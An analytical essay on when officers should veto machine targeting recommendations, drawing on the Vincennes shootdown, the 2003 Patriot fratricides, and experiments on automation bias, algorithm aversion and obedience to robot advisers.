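Commanders, rather than the officer at the console, usually choose k. They do so when they decide how much uncertainty to accept, usually without writing down a number. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) argue in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the use of Lavender, an Israeli AI system that helps to pick out suspected fighters in Gaza, reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted. A commander who accepts targets with up to a 20% chance of being wrong is treating a wrongful killing as no more than four times as bad as a missed target. An officer who thinks it is 20 times as bad should want to stop any strike with more than about a 5% chance of being wrong. The two will keep disagreeing about which strikes to stop, even if they agree on every fact.

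People disagree about k partly because a missed target may go on to kill the commander's own soldiers, whereas a wrongful strike kills strangers who had no say in the matter. They also disagree about whether killing is worse than letting people die. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. People who care only about the number of deaths will call this a bias, while those who think soldiers have a special duty not to kill the innocent will call it good sense. Experiments can't settle this moral disagreement.

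k also varies by target. Missing a rocket crew that is about to fire is much worse than missing a clerk, and a strike on a mistaken address may kill one person or a family of ten. A lawyer might object that no number can capture such things. That's a good reason not to let software do the calculation, but anyone who approves some uncertain targets and refuses others is already making the trade-off.

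### Most vetoes can be mistaken and still worth making

Suppose a targeting program makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. A human reviewer stops six of the wrong ones, but also stops nine correct ones.

| | Wrong | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Approved | 4 | 81 | 85 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The reviewer's 15 vetoes reduce wrongful strikes from 10 to 4, but 9 of the vetoes are mistaken. An auditor who looked only at the vetoes would see that most were mistaken and might blame algorithm aversion.

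If a wrongful killing is nine times as bad as a missed target (k = 9), approving everything does 90 units of harm, from ten wrongful killings. The reviewer cuts this to 45, from four wrongful killings at 9 units each and nine missed targets at 1 unit each. The reviewer is worth having if a wrongful killing is more than one and a half times as bad as a missed target.

The reviewer's vetoes help only because the reviewer's doubts are informative. A recommendation the reviewer doubts has a 40% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for one picked at random. Someone who vetoed 15 recommendations at random would on average stop 1.5 wrong ones and 13.5 sound ones, and the harm would still be 90.

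Four of the 85 approvals are still wrong. If a wrongful killing is more than about 20 times as bad as a missed target, even the recommendations that passed review are too risky, on average, to act on. It would then be more sensible to stop using the program until somebody improves it than to ask the reviewer to try harder.

### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, the US Navy's most advanced air-defence system, which tracks many aircraft at once and guides missiles against them. Writers on military AI cite the case as evidence both that people trust machines too much and that they trust them too little.

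The Navy was in the Persian Gulf to protect merchant ships during the Iran-Iraq War. That morning Iranian gunboats fired towards the cruiser's helicopter, and Captain Will Rogers chased them at high speed. Cox (2018), director of the Navy's own history office, records in *The Fog of War* that the chase took the ship into Iranian waters, against standing orders. The Vincennes opened fire on the boats four minutes before the airliner took off.

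The official inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), reconstructed what happened next from the ship's data tapes and from witnesses. Bandar Abbas was both a military and a civilian airfield, and an operator labelled the new aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" as it flew out over the sea. Aircraft transponders answer radio queries with a code. Only military aircraft answer in Mode II, but both military and civilian aircraft can use Mode III. The airliner gave a Mode III code throughout.

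About three minutes after take-off, the crew member responsible for identification saw a Mode II code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced a possible F-14. The code came from a separate readout, which followed an aircraft only if the operator adjusted it by hand. He had left it set on the area of the airfield for almost 90 seconds. The inquiry concluded that it had probably picked up a military aircraft parked on the ground, whose signal travelled unusually far in that day's weather.

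Another crew member then tagged the aircraft as an F-14 on the large display. About a minute later an officer jumped up and told Rogers "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. Nobody else in the room challenged the identification. A sailor had checked the airline timetable but, Cox explains, missed the flight because the room was dark, the time zones differed and the airliner had left late.

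Rogers told his superiors that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. They agreed, but told him to warn it first. The ship sent repeated warnings on distress frequencies, which the pilot, busy talking to air traffic controllers, was probably not monitoring. At 20 miles Rogers held his fire because the aircraft was giving off no radar signals. Meanwhile one of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to aim the other had thrown books and equipment across the room.

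In the last minute, an operator began calling out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, when it was actually climbing through about 12,000 feet. Rogers's chief adviser on air defence passed on the report without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told the inquiry. Rogers fired when the aircraft was about ten miles away, and the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet.

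Nobody has fully explained the report of a descent. Navy doctors suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. Fogarty also thought the operator might have confused range with altitude. Cox's explanation is that the computer had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a US Navy jet descending far away, so when Rogers asked about the old number, he got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. The inquiry ruled out one kind of mix-up between track numbers. But Cox may well be at least partly right, because the inquiry's own timeline shows an operator briefly calling up the old number and getting an aircraft 110 miles away at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that the Vincennes later reported for its target.

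The crew's version became the first public account. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially announced that the aircraft had been diving and flying outside its usual air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. They offer it as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can cause. Brookings' *In the Loop* gives almost the opposite account: the computer displayed the airliner as an F-14, and the crew trusted the computer over the hard data. The Stanley Center likewise blames Aegis for the misidentification and the crew for trusting it too much.

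The inquiry supports neither version. When Crowe endorsed it, he pointed out that the Navy had never claimed Aegis could tell one type of aircraft from another. People had to do that. A crew member had put the F-14 label on the screen, and there was no message reading "airliner" for anyone to reject.

Aegis accurately showed the aircraft climbing steadily and sending a Mode III code but no military code, which suggested an airliner. This wasn't proof, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode III and followed the airline routes. Still, Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. Rogers was misled mostly by what his own crew told him. Machine error contributed only through the readout set on the airfield, which the crew trusted too much.

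Nobody on the Vincennes turned down a machine's advice, so the case is a poor example of algorithm aversion and a better one of people failing to check their displays. *Machine Failing* (2024) takes a third view, counting the Vincennes among four cases for its theory that flaws in the way armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents. Rogers's large display could not show altitude, so checking whether the aircraft was climbing meant turning to a smaller readout in the middle of a gun battle. Fogarty's inquiry lends this view some support, since it asked the Navy to consider putting altitude on the large display and making the identification readout follow the aircraft.

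### The captain who thought it was no threat

Commander David Carlson, captain of the frigate USS Sides, gives his account in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*. He was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and saw nearly the same picture over a data link. The Vincennes's crew had told him the aircraft was an F-14. He had the Sides point its missile-guidance radar at it, which normally made Iranian military aircraft turn back, but this one did not react. A fighter would usually detect the radar, but an airliner has no equipment to do so. He concluded the aircraft was not a threat because it was climbing, slow and giving off no radar signals, and because no F-14 had ever attacked a ship.

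Carlson's own account and the inquiry both suggest that he still thought the aircraft was probably an F-14 but doubted that it was attacking. Cox, however, writes that Carlson took it for a civilian airliner. Carlson was right that it should not be shot down, even though he had misidentified it.

Then Carlson heard Rogers announce that he would fire. Carlson asked the people around him what on earth Rogers was doing, and went through the evidence again. But the Vincennes had Aegis and an intelligence team, and he thought, "He must know something I don't know." He said nothing to Rogers. Some of Carlson's crew had worked out from the transponder code that this was the kind of flight that carried pilgrims. Two of them recalled the assessment, and one said they had reported it to the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it.

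Carlson could not have vetoed the attack, since the Vincennes had just taken tactical control of his ship. But he had two or three minutes in which he could have radioed Rogers and asked him to check the transponder code again. The request would have taken a few seconds and left Rogers free to fire, so even a small chance that Rogers was wrong justified asking. Carlson later agreed. In a 1989 article quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*, he admitted that he had wondered "aloud in disbelief" without pushing for a new check.

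He talked himself out of a sound judgement by assuming that a ship with better equipment must have better reasons. He doesn't describe being afraid, so it would be unfair to call his silence cowardice. It probably took more nerve to criticise a fellow captain in print a year later, while he was still in the Navy.

### Was Rogers wrong to fire?

Crowe thought Rogers had "no other prudent or responsible course". Crowe and Fogarty stressed how little time Rogers had and the false reports he was receiving. The U.S. Naval Institute article argues that Rogers had created much of the time pressure himself by spending half an hour racing into a fight with small boats. That criticism is strong, because an officer's own earlier decisions may leave no good options in the final seconds.

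The odds that an aircraft is military are hard to judge from past challenges, because ships challenge the aircraft that already look suspicious. In the month before the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A captain who learned from those figures would expect an aircraft he was challenging to be military. Yet more than 1,000 airline flights crossed the area every week, and ten were due to leave Bandar Abbas on the day of the shootdown.

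Even a real F-14 might not have intended to attack. The last confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping had been in February. But in April, Iranian fighters had taken off during a battle with the Americans, and one had ignored warnings and kept coming. Rogers was now in another battle.

Crowe's defence also contains a judgement about k. He argued that the captain would have been obliged to treat the aircraft as he would an F-14 for as long as it remained a possible hostile. Taken literally, this means that any real chance of an attack justifies shooting, however likely the aircraft is to be full of passengers. That could be right only if killing 290 civilians hardly counted against the danger to the ship. Crowe presumably didn't believe that, and he listed other signs of danger, such as the aircraft's course and its silence. But under such a rule, the officer who called out "possible COMAIR"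 could not have changed anything, because saying that the aircraft might be an airliner did not rule out an attack.

### Does restraint deserve the benefit of the doubt?

There is a case for vetoing a recommended strike when the officer is torn. A killing can't be undone, but the army can often find a target again if it holds fire. People also tend to go along with machines, so a doubt that persists despite that tendency is likely to have some basis.

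Lukas Filler raises the main difficulty in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*. He argues that a commander who refuses a more precise AI tool in favour of a slower or less discriminating human process does not stay innocent, because people die who could have lived. In such cases "restraint itself becomes ethically costly". His argument is about refusing to use AI at all, where the alternative is another way of attacking. It applies less directly to an officer who vetoes one strike, after which there may be no attack, but it still applies because some of the nine sound targets in the example above would go on to kill.

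In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly fired missiles at the frigate USS Stark. The Stark did not shoot back, and 37 of its sailors died. The Navy then revised its rules to emphasise that captains did not have to wait to be shot at and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their crews. Fogarty listed the memory of the Stark among the reasons Rogers fired, and the lesson the Navy drew from that attack contributed to 290 more deaths.

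Whether an operator should override the machine when in doubt probably depends on what the weapon is for. When software proposes a person or a building that is not about to hurt anyone, waiting usually does little harm, so an operator in doubt should veto the strike. When a battery is defending a town against missiles, an operator in doubt should often let it fire. Shooting at a missile that isn't there may waste an interceptor and hurt nobody, while failing to shoot at a real one may kill hundreds. The decision is harder when the target could be an aircraft, because there may be people aboard.

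The presumption should also favour restraint, rather than just disagreement with the machine. A habit of distrusting computers would not have helped Flight 655, because the computer's data supported sparing it.

Enemies can also learn the rule. If ships always hold fire on anything that uses a civilian code and follows an airline route, attackers will do both. Iraqi warplanes had already flown along the air routes on their way to attack ships in the Gulf. Each such trick makes a civilian signal weaker evidence of a civilian aircraft, which puts passengers on real airliners at greater risk.

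The best answer is to base the presumption of harmlessness on something an attacker cannot easily imitate. Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was harmless. He proposed telling Iran that American ships would treat aircraft crossing the Gulf as harmless only above 25,000 feet, with an exception for small aircraft and helicopters that announced themselves by radio. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, rejected the proposal because the international civil aviation body was already handling the matter. The proposal would have protected Flight 655 only if Iran had also changed the route, because the airliner's assigned altitude was 14,000 feet.

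## How often do people override machine advice about whether to kill?

Three research teams have counted how often volunteers kept to their own judgement when a machine advised them in a simulated military task, and the results vary widely. In an American drone simulation, people changed their first answer in about six out of ten disagreements with a robot. Cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, rarely switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice, and Australian cadets deciding whether to shoot seem to have mostly ignored the machine's labels. The tasks were very different, which explains much of the variation.

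### A drone simulation with random advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants controlled a simulated armed drone. At each of 12 destinations, they saw eight grey aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence. A robot then gave its own answer, participants answered again, and they chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

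The robot's answers were worthless because it could not process the images. The researchers had programmed it to contradict the participant in half the trials, regardless of who was right. It introduced itself as able to process such images, though fallible, and participants could not find out otherwise because they never learned whether their answers were correct. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also told participants that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so never firing was not a safe choice.

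In the first experiment, 135 students worked with either a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of it. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 58.3% of their identifications and 61.9% of their decisions about whether to kill. They kept their answer 98.8% of the time when it agreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed.

Random advice did so much damage because the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed with a participant, even though random advice is right half the time overall. Since the robot disagreed at random, a participant who was right 72% of the time would also have been right in about 72% of the disputed trials, and the robot in the other 28%. The students' final accuracy in those trials fell between the 28% they would have scored by always giving way and the 72% they would have scored by ignoring the robot.

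People's accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50% only in the half of trials where the robot disagreed with them. In the other half, they almost always kept their first answer, so accuracy across all trials in the first experiment must have fallen to roughly 63%. UC Merced's announcement, *Study* (2024), gives the impression that accuracy fell to about 50% overall.

The second experiment took place online with 423 American adults, whose average age was 42. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 67.3% of their identifications and 66.7% of their kill decisions, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. The robot's appearance mattered little. People reversed 67.9% of identifications for an animated humanoid, 68.9% for a talking machine that looked nothing like a person, and 65.1% for the same machine when it showed its answers in a text box.

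In both experiments, people who had first identified civilians were less likely to change their minds than people who had first identified enemies. The statistical models imply that the odds of reversing a kill decision were a little over twice as high for the second group. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to kill better than bad advice to hold fire. This is encouraging for people at risk from a strike, but the participants knew that the enemies they spared could not shoot at them.

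### Identifying aircraft in seven seconds

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all with some university education and aged 25 or under. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. In most trials they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, and also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or as still in testing and training.

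The main results come from the easier trials, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's features.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted chance of following wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

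The adjusted rates in the last row are about twice as high as the raw ones because they have a different denominator. The raw rates are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. The adjusted rates come from a model of 870 trials in which the advice was wrong. The model also allows for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, but halving the raw denominators alone gives about 8% and 18%.

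The figure of about 45% for not adopting correct advice is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, which would make it far more common than automation bias in both groups. But the totals of 516 and 1,592 match the number of easier trials with AI advice of any kind, including advice that agreed with the participant's first answer. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed therefore seems to count as averse to algorithms. Such cases probably make up much of the 45%. The researchers concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

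Another weakness of the comparison is that the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The researchers argue that this matters little, because recognising a wing shape doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is a good argument about the identification task but a weaker one about how people respond to the advice, since three years of using chatbots may have made people more willing to trust AI, or more familiar with its mistakes. The comparison can't separate any such change from the effect of military education. The cadets were also 72% male and all at an American academy, while the civilians were 43% male and came from countries including China, Russia and Japan.

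The cadets switched their answers more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when it was still in testing (4.6%). The civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Giving more weight to a better-tested adviser is sensible, whether the adviser is a machine or a person. The cadets may have learned to do this at West Point, or the academy may admit people who already do it.

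### The man with the camera

At the Australian Defence Force Academy, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 54 cadets in August 2024 and another 27 in September. The cadets each played a gunner operating a remote weapon to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared and eventually took out a weapon, a camera or a phone. They had orders to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had a correct AI label, some had an incorrect one and some had no label.

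The labels had no significant effect on whether cadets made the right decision. In the first round, cadets decided correctly in 78.6% of clips with correct labels and 75.9% of clips with incorrect ones. The researchers suspected that the cadets could see too clearly to need the labels, so they darkened and blurred the footage for the second round. Correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4% overall, but the cadets did slightly better with incorrect labels (72.2%) than with correct ones (69.4%), presumably by chance.

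These results do not prove that labels are harmless. The second round had only 27 cadets, who each watched six clips from each of two settings, giving 162 decisions per setting, or about 54 for each kind of label. In one of the blurred settings, the margin of error was so wide that a correct label could have doubled the odds of a right decision or cut them by a third. The cadets thought the labels made a difference, and when the blurred clips carried incorrect labels, their most common answer, at 45.2%, was that the label had made their decision worse.

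The most worrying result concerns the camera, which had an unusual shape. When a man in military clothing had an incorrect label, the researchers estimated that cadets had a 94% chance of deciding correctly if he carried a rifle, but only 32% if he carried the camera. They would therefore shoot the man with the camera about two-thirds of the time, and about four-fifths of the time in blurred footage. These figures are hard to reconcile with the general tendency to hesitate before shooting that the researchers describe. A correct label could have warned the cadets, but they mostly relied on what they thought they saw, so trusting one's own eyes over the machine can also lead to killing the wrong person.

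### Why the results differ

The biggest difference is probably whether people could check the advice for themselves. The Australian cadets could watch a man's hands, and Kahn and colleagues' participants could compare an aircraft with a guide. The drone participants had only their memory of a symbol shown for two-thirds of a second. In the first drone experiment, people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 before it gave its answer, compared with 49 for those who changed theirs. The Australian cadets stayed confident even when they were wrong.

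People who can see the evidence can also notice the machine's mistakes. Many of the Australian cadets reported that they stopped trusting the labels once they had noticed a wrong one. The drone robot was just as badly wrong, but participants couldn't see its errors, so they kept trusting it through all 12 trials. Similarly, when AI proposes targets from data about people's movements and contacts, an officer who approves a name may never learn that it was the wrong one, and so may never have a reason to trust the system less.

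Skill may explain part of the gap between cadets and civilians. In five practice trials without time pressure, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the civilians 52%, barely better than guessing. If each group was as accurate in the main test as in practice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in about 11% of the cases where it contradicted a right answer, and the civilians in about 35%. These rough estimates are a fairer comparison with the drone experiments than the published 3.9% and 9.0%, and they bring the civilians much closer to the drone participants. However, practice scores did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, so skill is only a plausible explanation.

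The evidence is mixed on whether attitudes to AI affect how people respond to its advice. In the drone experiments, people who considered the robot intelligent were more likely to reverse their decisions. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, found something similar when they asked 295 people to tell real faces from AI-generated ones, giving them guidance that was right only half the time. Among those who believed the guidance came from AI, people with more positive attitudes to AI did worse. But attitudes to AI made no significant difference in the aircraft test.

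The three tasks also asked people to make different decisions. In the aircraft test, people only had to identify aircraft, not fire on them. In the drone and Australian experiments, they had to decide whether to fire on human beings on the ground. Holbrook and colleagues caution that their memory game does not resemble real military targeting and that they tested no trained personnel. The game does, however, put players in a position like that of someone who has to approve a target without being able to examine the evidence. The Australian clips put people in a position closer to that of a soldier with a clear view.

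### Advice about whom to sacrifice

In the experiments so far, people judged facts, such as the identity of a symbol, aircraft or object. A machine might also recommend how to weigh one group's lives against another's, and a person who knows all the facts can still disagree. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, tested this with 62 US military cadets. For three months, 41 worked with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one in a simulated command centre, where the assistant gathered intelligence and checked targets.

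The cadets then faced a written dilemma about a war. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians (about 6 million deaths) to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers (about 4 million). After they made a first choice, their assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, which meant letting all the civilians die. Thirty of the 62 then changed their choice in that direction. The share was almost the same with the robot assistant (20 of 41) as with the human one (10 of 21), though the groups were too small to rule out a difference of 20 percentage points.

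The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths. Of the 30 cadets who had shifted, 28 shifted again, and 16 returned to their original choice. About a third of all the cadets finished with a choice more protective of civilians than their original, and only one cadet finished with a less protective choice.

The cadets moved one way and then the other, but it is unclear whether the advice caused this, because every cadet received it in the same order and no group answered three times without advice. Some may have moved back because the second recommendation persuaded them, and others because it gave them an excuse to return to their own view. Being asked again may also have made some think harder.

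The cadets' explanations suggest that they weighed the advice more than they simply obeyed it. No more than 8% of the explanations at either stage amounted to "just following" the adviser. Many cadets who had a robot assistant refused its advice because soldiers had signed up to fight and civilians had not. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer". A cadet who had a human assistant gave "He's an idiot" as the reason for rejecting the advice.

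### Persuaded or afraid?

One condition for moral courage is that the person expects to suffer for refusing, and these experiments lacked it. The drone participants had a choice, and many had doubts, but they had nothing to lose by ignoring the robot. The American and Australian cadets had nothing to lose either, and none of the participants faced a commander, a colleague or an inquiry. The experiments therefore could not show whether an officer who vetoed a bad target in them would still approve it in a command post.

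Most of the drone participants who reversed their decisions seem to have done so because they thought the robot was better at the task. In the second experiment, participants rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, and the wider this gap, the more often they reversed. They gave these ratings after the task, so some may have rated the robot highly to justify having followed it. The machine with the text box provides stronger evidence. It gave its answer and did not react to people's choices, while the talking robots made remarks such as "Thank you for changing your mind". Yet the text box had almost as much influence as the robots, when it should have had much less if people had mainly been trying to avoid the robot's disapproval.

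"Persuaded" may be too strong a word, because in the first experiment the people who reversed were about 49% confident in their original answer and 48% confident in the new one. They seem to have been close to guessing and to have let the robot decide. That was not cowardly or, given what they knew, foolish, because a system that claims to analyse images might well be more accurate than their partial memory of a symbol. Their mistake was to trust the machine so much when nobody had shown them that it was accurate.

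These people needed evidence about how often the robot was right, or another look at the picture. More courage would not have helped them. UC Merced quotes Holbrook as recommending "a healthy skepticism about AI", which would have improved their accuracy but does not give anyone the nerve to refuse.

The people who held firm weren't necessarily brave, either. They became about nine percentage points less confident after the robot disagreed, so contradicting it may have been slightly uncomfortable, but they faced no blame and no risk to their careers. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend that future experiments raise the stakes, partly to learn whether people rely on AI to spread the blame.

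### When a robot gives the orders

Obedience experiments come closer to making refusal unpleasant. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told people to give what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks to a man who made mistakes in a learning task. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment with 740 participants, of whom 43.6% continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Obedience varied with several factors, including how far away the experimenter was and whether others in the group pressed the participant to disobey.

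In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023), 20 people took orders from a humanoid robot and 20 from a professor. For ethical reasons the experiment stopped at the tenth button, which stood for 150 volts, and nobody received a real shock. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, 90% of each group pressed all ten buttons. The two people who defied the robot both stopped at the eighth button, and the two who defied the professor stopped at the seventh and the ninth.

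The matching percentages don't establish that the robot had as much authority as a professor, because 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The 90% rate also doesn't show that people today are more obedient than Milgram's participants, because his went on to much higher voltages. Participants may also have been obeying the university that put the robot in charge.

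This experiment made refusal uncomfortable, since participants had to defy an authority openly and spoil a scientific study, but the discomfort ended when they left the room. The robot also gave orders, and a recommendation should be easier to refuse unless everyone treats it as an order.

Larger or longer experiments suggest that people obey robots somewhat less than they obey other people. *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025) found that 63% of participants obeyed a humanoid robot supervising a tedious job, compared with 75% who obeyed a person. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021), participants searched blurry radar images for hostile vehicles, and a coach urged them to keep practising when they asked to stop. People complied with a robot coach for up to 11 minutes, but less than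 with a human one. The same was true of a second group, whose members were used to a strict chain of command.

Neither task involved harming anyone, and participants who refused risked only being impolite. Still, if a robot has less authority than a person, an officer's main difficulty in vetoing a target may be the commander who bought the machine, trusts it and is waiting for an answer, rather than the machine itself.

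### Future officers who were free to disobey

The best evidence on refusal among future officers comes from an experiment with no machine adviser. Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, studied 53 officer cadets from Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Each cadet lay in a brain scanner watching live video of a stranger's hand. In each of two sessions, the cadet heard an experimenter give 120 orders, 80 of them to send the stranger an electric shock. The cadet pressed one button to send the shock and another to withhold it. The stranger worked for the researchers, and the shocks made the hand twitch visibly but were too weak to hurt.

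The cadets disobeyed less often than 56 civilians who had taken the same test. Fewer of them refused nearly every order to give a shock, and none disobeyed by giving extra shocks. The cadets who refused most often gave moral reasons, and reported more guilt and sadness.

Participants earned €0.05 per shock, so refusing every order in a session cost them only €4. Cadets may not earn extra income during working hours, so the researchers gave each cadet's earnings to a charity the cadet chose. This gave kind-hearted cadets a small reason to press the button. The researchers also told everyone explicitly that they did not have to follow the orders. They added this instruction after nobody disobeyed in pilot tests.

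West Point cadets resisted bad machine advice better than civilians did, while cadets in Belgium resisted harmful human orders less. Even apart from the difference in country, these findings are compatible, because resisting bad advice about an aircraft mostly requires knowing about aircraft and having reasonable expectations of the machine, while resisting a harmful order requires defying the person who gave it. An officer who rejects an AI's target in front of a commander who wants it approved has to do both, and being good at judging the machine's advice may not help the officer defy the commander.

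Many officers only pass a decision along, while others choose the target and fire the weapon. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, a related set of experiments, covers this role. Forty participants each received 30 orders to have a victim shocked and had to relay them to another person. On average they passed on about 25. Twelve participants disobeyed at least some of the time, ten of them to spare the victim. When participants could decide for themselves, they ordered about 24 shocks out of a possible 60, whether a human or a robot carried them out.

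That last result counts against one version of the moral buffer, because acting through a robot did not make people harsher. It does not show whether acting on a machine's recommendation would. Commanders have a better excuse when a program recommended the victim than when they chose the victim themselves and a robot only carried out the order.

### How to measure courage

An experiment on courage would have to separate what people believe from what they are willing to do about it. The simplest way would be to ask participants for a private judgement after seeing the machine's advice, then for a decision that other people can see and punish. The researchers would keep the evidence the same and change only the penalty for refusing.

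Suppose 100 officers each receive an AI's recommendation to strike a building that in fact holds civilians. Sixty accept the recommendation, and 40 privately conclude that it is wrong. When refusing is free, 38 of those 40 veto the strike. When it means arguing with a senior officer and losing a week's pay, only 15 do. Of the 85 officers who then approve the strike, 60 were persuaded and 25 knew better. An experiment that recorded only the final decisions would lump them together, and one that made refusal free would miss nearly all of the 25. (These numbers are invented.)

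Parts of this design already exist. Holbrook and colleagues recorded judgements and confidence before and after the advice. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) describes a way to study refusal using real, mildly painful shocks. Volunteers take turns giving and receiving the shocks, so researchers don't need to deceive anyone about the victim. The experimenter can also offer payment or a reason for obeying. Researchers could replace the experimenter's order with a machine's recommendation, then add a human superior who wants it followed.

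They would also need different participants. The military volunteers in the main studies of machine advice were all cadets, and only four of the 81 Australians had any combat experience. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and with mid-career and late-career officers. They also cite surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, which suggest that American military personnel in some samples trust AI in theory but are conservative about how to use and supervise it. As with Skitka's students, these attitudes may not predict behaviour.

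Serving officers might do better than cadets because they know more. They might also do worse, because an officer who annoys a general may lose a promotion, while a cadet loses nothing by annoying an experimenter. Ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers threaten real careers, so experiments can measure only the effect of small penalties. Evidence about larger penalties has to come from real operations, where nobody records an officer's private doubts before the decision.

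## How do time limits, workload and blame make overriding rare?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. Soldiers had at least a nominal chance to stop both engagements, and official investigators later examined why they hadn't. The investigators' findings are good evidence that short deadlines, training and agreement among colleagues discourage vetoes. The evidence for workload, the moral buffer and unequal blame is weaker, and some of it is inference.

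### A minute to decide

The Tornado was flying back to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March when it appeared on the screen of a Patriot battery watching for ballistic missiles. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent an identification query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet as it began its descent.

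A minute was far too short to discover what had gone wrong. The computer defined anti-radiation missiles broadly enough to cover the many types available around the world, so a Tornado coming in to land could fit the definition. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, which the cockpit did not display. The battery lacked the codes for an identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider air picture.

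The computer already counted the lack of a reply as one reason to classify an object as hostile. The crew's unanswered query may have looked like independent confirmation, but it largely repeated one of the machine's own tests. Petrov's 28 or 29 levels of checks may have had the same weakness.

The British board of inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had delayed, because its flight path was changing. But a crew that waits while a real anti-radiation missile approaches may die. Nobody can properly compare the risks of firing and waiting in 60 seconds, though planners could have done so before the war. The board thought the computer's criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq, and it criticised training that had prepared crews for generic threats instead of teaching them to identify false alarms.

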